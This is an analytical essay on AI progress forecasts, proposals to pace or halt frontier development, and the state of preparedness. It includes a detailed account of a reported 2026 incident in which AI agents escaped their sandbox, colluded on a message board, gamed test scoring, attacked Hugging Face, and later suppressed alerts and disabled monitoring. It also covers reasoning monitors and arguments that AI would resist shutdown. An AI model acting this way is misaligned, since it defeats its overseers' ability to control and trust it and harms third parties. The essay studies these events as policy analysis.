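Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. On this forecast, AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

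Progress in mathematics did most to persuade Patel. He accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new mathematical questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as answers, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe for training better models, which it can test by experiment. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. A friend of his who works in AI thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier because they already knew its main ingredient.

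This is a good argument that AI can do much of the work without great originality, but it applies less to the cost of full-size experiments.

Patel and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about something close to that cost. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only explosion within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

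Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would last until research efficiency had improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research by about 2027, and he thinks the faster research would remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do.

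Erdil still expects that in 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two forecasts also cover different milestones, since Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, which probably includes physical work, while Patel's 2030 date is for matching experts, which may not. Patel doesn't think current models could replace most office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. His 2030 date depends on automated research making many years of progress in one year.

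In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that Kokotajlo's group and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, changed their forecasts in the same month as Patel, and in a similar way, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. thezvi agreed with the direction of the changes but asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months. The changes owe a good deal to one report with much of its evidence removed, so they are weaker confirmation than several independent judgments would be.

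### Evidence or views of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about how technology changes history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weaker ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

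Fisher and Severini trace the division to differing beliefs about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. They use the American historian Henry Adams as an example of how little a real trend can prove. In 1904 Adams turned the doubling of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

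Their account fits the interviews with researchers well. Academics who are skeptical of an intelligence explosion and company staff who take the idea seriously both argue from history, but the academics point to decades of disappointment and the company staff to a few years of rapid success. No experiment can show which period is the better guide to the next ten years.

It fits Erdil and Kokotajlo less well, because both expect AI to transform society. They differ mainly over how much software can improve while hardware stays fixed, and companies could measure much of that. Some skeptics have also made their position depend on evidence. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that AI is a "normal technology", but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he now adds that this holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility he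 says people should take seriously.

The same evidence can support opposite forecasts. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find and that an explosion is less likely. Someone who expects an explosion can accept these findings, as the example of Moore's law showed. Until companies publish enough to settle the question, people will rely on their views of history.

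### What company leaders gain by exaggerating or playing down

Company leaders know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain from what others believe. Field and colleagues interviewed a startup founder who said the leading companies had to raise another $20 billion every year, which depended on managing investors' expectations. Even warnings of disaster can benefit these leaders. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who accused some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from new competitors, though he has his own interest as an investor in such competitors.

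Belief in a coming transformation also puts pressure on the leading companies. If the first to automate research might keep its lead permanently, each has a reason to hurry, and when one hurries, the others have more reason to do so.

Leaders can also gain by understating progress. Admitting that AI is speeding up AI research could attract regulators, show rivals which methods work, or oblige a company to adopt the costly safeguards in its safety policy. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out the company's central estimate of its speed-up.

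According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Companies selling shares have an incentive to emphasize rapid growth, but investors can sue over misleading statements, so the filing deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast.

Employees of rival companies have interests as well. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, doubted METR's finding about Anthropic. Hyperdimensional, whose author also works at OpenAI, mentions complaints about the missing data and the argument that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' abilities. The complaint about missing data is fair whoever makes it, but METR had already rejected the computing power explanation.

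Todd's scoring offers a way to judge AI leaders without guessing their motives. Their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given 6 to 18 months to come true. Those predictions concerned products and abilities that outsiders could soon check, so their record doesn't similarly support Altman's and Musk's announcements that the singularity has begun.

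## The argument that society is not prepared

The case for preparing now does not require any of these forecasts to be right. It requires only a real chance of very fast progress, and it has three steps:

1. AI's abilities grow faster than governments, courts and other institutions learn to handle them.
2. Some of the harms that could follow are permanent, so nobody gets a second try.
3. People therefore have to prepare for those harms before they happen.

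Societies have mostly made technology safe by learning from accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, regulators change the rules, and fewer planes crash afterwards. AI could progress too fast for investigators to finish their work, and it could cause permanent harm that leaves nobody able to use their findings.

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* relies on the first step. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, relies mainly on the second. It expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with present methods, so even a very quick government would learn nothing useful from the mistake.

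The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, use both steps. They also defend the third step's unstated assumption that people can do something useful now that smarter AI could not do better later.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced on them within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. People do not think faster because technology moves faster, so the compressed century would be like an ordinary one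 in which everybody was awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring about such a decade, and their estimate starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that, as of early 2025, AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies had 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and used it ten times as efficiently. While AI does a thousandth of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total soon grows nearly as fast as AI's research effort.

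They calculate that making a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, allowing for crowding and for ideas getting harder to find. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their cautious case, training runs stop growing and AI never sets off a software explosion. Once AI's research effort matches that of humans, it still grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement.

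The margin matters only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In the earlier example, where thinking and computing power were complements (σ = 0.5), unlimited thinking only doubled research effort, so ten million times as much thinking could not more than double it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design better experiments, use simulations and get more out of old data. They add that fields could average a century's worth of progress in a decade even if particle physics and medicine made none, provided that others, such as mathematics and computer science, advanced enough.

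That makes the estimate easier to defend but weakens the warning. A century of progress in mathematics would not by itself give anyone a new weapon, and many of the dangers they list depend on laboratories or factories, where they expect slower progress. Cyberattacks and mass persuasion are the clearest exceptions.

### Challenges besides AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on whether people keep control of AI. They think a society whose AI systems all obeyed would still face several decisions that are hard to reverse:

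- New weapons could become cheap. One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.
- A dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Robot soldiers that obey one person would remove that check.
- A regime could train AI systems to hold its values permanently and copy them without change, as no government has managed with human supporters.
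- If AI systems can have experiences, people will have to decide what they are owed. Giving every copy a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.
- A country or company that built industry in space first could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone.
- AI that argues better than people could spread falsehoods, or make people so wary that they also reject true and important ideas.

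The obvious reply is that superintelligence, if it stays under control, can deal with all of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little sense in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

Other problems would arrive before superintelligence could help solve them. Someone might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came afterwards. Some solutions also take years. Politicians in office when an intelligence explosion begins will have been elected before it, and a new treaty can take longer to negotiate than the explosion lasts.

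Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of having all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the bargain would be hard to keep because the winner would have every reason to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very challenging.

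### Amodei's change of mind

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared around 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would worry about whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, and whether a dictator or company controlled it. The adviser would also worry about mass unemployment and unforeseen side effects. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI could become the equivalent of such a country within one or two years.

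He nevertheless called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every democratic country held back, authoritarian ones would continue. He saw room only for a slight moderation. Democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

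By 12 September Amodei wanted more than that. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a large group of agents could pursue a harmful plan together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed supports his first reason. The botnet forecast is his own guess, and its earliest date is March 2027.

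Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because there was nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the dangers of those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and how to prevent it. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

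1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own staff, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments, since antitrust law may forbid competitors to make such a deal, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June.
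3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Pacing, as he uses the term, would let training and technical progress continue, but slowly enough to leave time to make each model safe.

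### Warnings from the staff

Amodei published the essay a few days after Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, the fullest account, reports that he said many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to race in case someone less careful won. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He was hopeful about agreements among American companies but thought that preventing a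 global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making models do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In a separate statement, about 1,337 employees of the leading Western laboratories, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, as Clark reported.

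Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what people inside the companies fear, and Hubinger's agreement strengthens it, since he had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer. Their statements are weaker evidence that the fears are correct. Nobody at these companies has seen a superintelligence, and people who join a company because they think AI is dangerous tend to keep thinking so. But staff can judge very well whether their company has a plan, and Hubinger's admission bears directly on whether society is prepared.

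### The case for stopping

MIRI thinks nobody should build superintelligence for now. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) first argues that AI will not stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to beating every human in three days. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Companies train a model by rewarding its behavior, which does not let them choose the aims behind that behavior. Whatever aims a superintelligence had, more resources would help it achieve them, and so would preventing people from switching it off. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

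Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that trial and error would not help. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair in flight, where some flaws first appear. Similarly, researchers can test AI systems that are too weak to take over, but the first one strong enough to do so has to be safe from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building such a system, with controls on the chips it would need.

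In January, Amodei accepted that the danger was real but said that people who argue as MIRI does mistake a vague story about incentives for proof. Models learn many humanlike motives from the text they are trained on, and he saw little sign that they pursue one narrow goal above all else. He called the idea that they would a hidden assumption. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* said that MIRI's side had argued carefully for this idea as a conclusion.

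The two sides disagree most about whether lessons from today's models will still hold for much stronger ones. If those lessons hold, a year or two of study could make a great difference, as Amodei hopes. If they don't, that time would mostly be spent on the wrong problem, and only a halt would help. MIRI's confidence is hard to justify from a chain of likely steps. If each of four independent steps had an 80 percent chance of being right, the conclusion would have a 41 percent chance, though that would still justify drastic measures.

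### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, dispute the first step of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. A new method can appear in months, but companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Adoption is slower still where a mistake could kill someone, because regulators and insurers want evidence first.

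Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to strict limits on who may build powerful AI. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a criminal, so a filter in the recipient's mail system is a better defence than a restriction on the model. Limits would also leave a few companies in control of powerful AI, so one failure could do more damage and fewer outsiders would be looking for flaws. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures could cause the concentration of power that people fear.

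The small effect of AI on employment and economic output up to late 2026 fits this view well. But some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. A company can use a new model to develop its successor as soon as training ends, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face although no hospital or factory had adopted them. Amodei argues that even in ordinary business, slow adoption only delays the effects, because startups built around AI will replace companies that do not change. Resilience also offers little protection against a harm that nobody survives or that leaves one group permanently in power.

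Narayanan and Kapoor have since said when their view would stop applying. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan also made an exception for recursive self-improvement in 2026. He and Kapoor still think slow change is much more likely than Kokotajlo does, but they accept that signs of recursive self-improvement would call for a different policy.

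### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics think the debate focuses on the wrong dangers. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it dwelt on imagined future risks and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Legislators have limited time, and hearings about extinction leave less of it for problems such as hiring software that rejects people unfairly. Companies may also prefer to discuss a distant catastrophe because nobody can sue them for it yet.

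In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, using experiments on 10,800 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but not about how legislators divide their time.

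People who take the risk of extinction seriously can also insist that companies pay for ordinary harms. In his second "Pacing the Frontier" essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability, and that obeying those laws should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

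### The race with China

The most common objection in Washington is that a slowdown would give China the lead. President Trump called fear of AI a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's January essay made the same objection more carefully, and the September essay does not resolve it.

The effect of a slowdown depends on the size of the lead and on what the rival does. If American companies were nine months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese companies continued as before, the lead would be gone in 18 months. It would last longer if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models, because they would slow down too. Better chip controls could extend it further. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. That supports a slowdown of months, but Amodei's extra year or two would probably need China's agreement.

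Beijing has reasons to doubt the offer. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described pacing as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It also describes a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the lagging country keeps sprinting while the leader pauses. In the model, the lagging country stops sprinting when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might do more than export controls, but the essay gives the subject one sentence.

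MIRI replies that nobody wins a race to build something that also kills the winner. This argument works only for people who accept MIRI's view of the risk. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and expects a rival's victory to be permanent may still prefer to race.

### Who would set the pace

Some critics doubt that anyone can control the speed of AI research, or that the companies should be the ones to try. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites could count missiles to verify later agreements, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

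Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not trust Amodei to restrain it. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks listen because a government can punish them. Amodei was also not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that costly rules would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Altman weakened the case for the exemption when he said companies did not need to wait for it.

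Amodei's November essay addresses some of this. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he now wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, which would give evaluators the power that Karpf found missing. He also suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop the next one. An inspector inside the company can check two dates much more easily than a rate of improvement. The wait would also set a minimum time between generations, and in Ord's analysis such a minimum rules out a true singularity. With a 60-day wait, AI could go through at most about six generations a year.

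Each of those generations could still be a very large improvement, and a company could try to avoid the wait by doing the research with many slightly older models. The rule would also need to apply in every country with a leading developer. Amodei's interest in slowing his competitors is a good reason for someone else to write the limits, though it does not make his proposal wrong.

### When early preparation would be wasted or harmful

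Preparation would be wasted if institutions turned out to have enough time, either because slow adoption held back even dangerous uses or because AI research stalled for one of the reasons sceptics give. It would also be wasted if later AI could do the same work better and in time, as with the search for drugs. People might also prepare for the wrong things. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of the main challenges. They therefore favour general measures that would be useful even if an intelligence explosion never came, such as training officials to use AI and agreeing in advance on a sign that an explosion has begun.

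Drastic limits on AI could do harm by delaying its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million additional deaths, or less than 0.1 percent of the world's population. A delay that reduced the chance of extinction by a full percentage point would save more than ten times as many lives on average. On these numbers, the additional deaths are a weak objection to a short delay that reduces the risk of extinction that much.

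However, the delay would increase the danger if a less careful developer took the lead, or if governments enforced it with surveillance and powers that they never gave up. It could also make a later intelligence explosion faster. If companies held back their research on algorithms but kept buying chips, they would later have many easy improvements left to find and far more computing power to exploit them with. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making some of these algorithmic improvements earlier, so that fewer remain for AI to make all at once.

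## What preparation exists and how it has held up

Preparedness means being able to foresee, detect, limit and recover from the harms of fast AI progress. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested all four abilities. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have each published an account of it, so it is the best available evidence of how existing arrangements work under pressure.

### Ten weeks from the first sign

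The trouble began on 12 May, when an AI agent in a training run used shared software to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without the internet, but over the following weeks they got around both restrictions. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool also detected it, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

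In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair did not realise agents had been cooperating. Within days the agents had a new message board, which about 1,200 of them used between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it.

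AI agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. The company's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff shut it down early the next week. The company told law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without yet knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own AI on 20 July, a day after an alert about agents inside its network, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

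Hugging Face took a few days to notice the attack. OpenAI took about eight weeks, counting from when some of its staff first saw that agents had reached the internet. They saw this long before the attack, but either the people who could have stopped the tests did not hear about it, or they heard and were not persuaded to stop them.

### Foreseeing danger

Companies prepare mainly through safety frameworks, in which a developer lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and promises certain safeguards for any model that crosses it. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company that writes the framework also tests the models, judges the results and can change the terms.

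Thresholds do sometimes constrain companies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

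In July, an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack caused harm. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking for the test. It had put its strongest safeguards on the products it sells, but a model it never planned to release did most of the damage. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

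The problem was already known. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had broken out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, told KQED that models cheating their way through the infrastructure around them had been a focus of Herbert-Voss's work at the company.

In August, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that, at the end of July, it had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," the company said in a statement added to an article in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026). Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, now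 works on the safety of self-improving AI, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), which also lists three safety teams OpenAI had closed before.

Constantin complains that no single team now sees the whole picture. The July incident partly supports this, since it combined hacking skill, cheating that training had rewarded and teams that did not talk to each other. However, the Preparedness team existed throughout May, June and the attack itself, and it did not prevent any of this. Specialists who sit with the people running the experiments might notice trouble sooner. I expect the reporting line to matter more than the team's name, but no public evidence yet shows which arrangement works better.

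The US government has little capacity of its own to anticipate AI developments. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining leading models before release, but a check at that stage would have missed the main model in the July attack. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, in which senior officials will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both the scheme and the force.

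### Detecting it

OpenAI now requires automatic monitors to read a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in training or testing. No such monitors were running during the July tests. OpenAI says its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors using what it knew about this incident, and a model that misbehaved differently might get past them. An alert also achieves nothing if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened on 27 June. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the state's lawsuit, according to which OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to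 suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California also has the best-known American law on the subject, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, which is about as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic together took in every five minutes in July.

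The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting duty. An incident counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even when a company reports an incident, the public cannot get the report through a records request, and the legislature may see a redacted copy, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect.

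The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. From August 2026, the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so a model that never leaves the laboratory is largely exempt.

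The public therefore learns mostly what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company reported these incidents itself, and most may have been minor. Anthropic has disclosed four cases and Meta one. When a developer has reported none, outsiders can't tell whether it had no incidents or didn't disclose them.

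Outsiders can check a company's account if the company lets them in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR researchers and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for the full report that Greenblatt summarised. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the warnings staff missed in May and June, the safeguards and the planned repairs, which matter most for judging preparedness.

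METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators access like that of staff would at least have them in place before something goes wrong, and Anthropic has committed to it. But access does not make evaluators independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel has suggested that the state itself could assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

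### Limiting it

The company running a dangerous system is usually the only one that can stop it at short notice. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also introduced a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

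Half an hour is a great improvement on eight weeks. But Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, an average of nearly 300 an hour. At that pace, agents would take about 140 more actions before the deadline. OpenAI eventually wants a system that shuts down severe cases with no human involved.

The federal government's response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It asks each company to have controls that monitor its models and prevent them from hacking, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.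 According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House added deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist.

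Still, the Accord targets a real weakness. In June, a tool at OpenAI raised an alert, but nobody was responsible for combining alerts and sightings from different teams. An internal team of the kind the Accord describes could have done that, if it had the authority to stop a test.

California is trying to make such duties enforceable, though in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. SB 53 left both out. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. The state must publish the criteria for the framework by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

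On 18 November the governor's panel recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act, shortening the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and requiring companies to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also lists a power to cap recursive self-improvement. None of these proposals is law. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports the shutdown power and fuller incident reporting.

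A state kill switch would not have helped in July, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents and began doing so once it understood what they were doing. The switch is meant for a company that understands what its agents are doing and lets them continue, perhaps because it fears falling behind. Wider reporting rules come closer to addressing what went wrong, but the deadline would run only from when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not realize for eight weeks that it had one.

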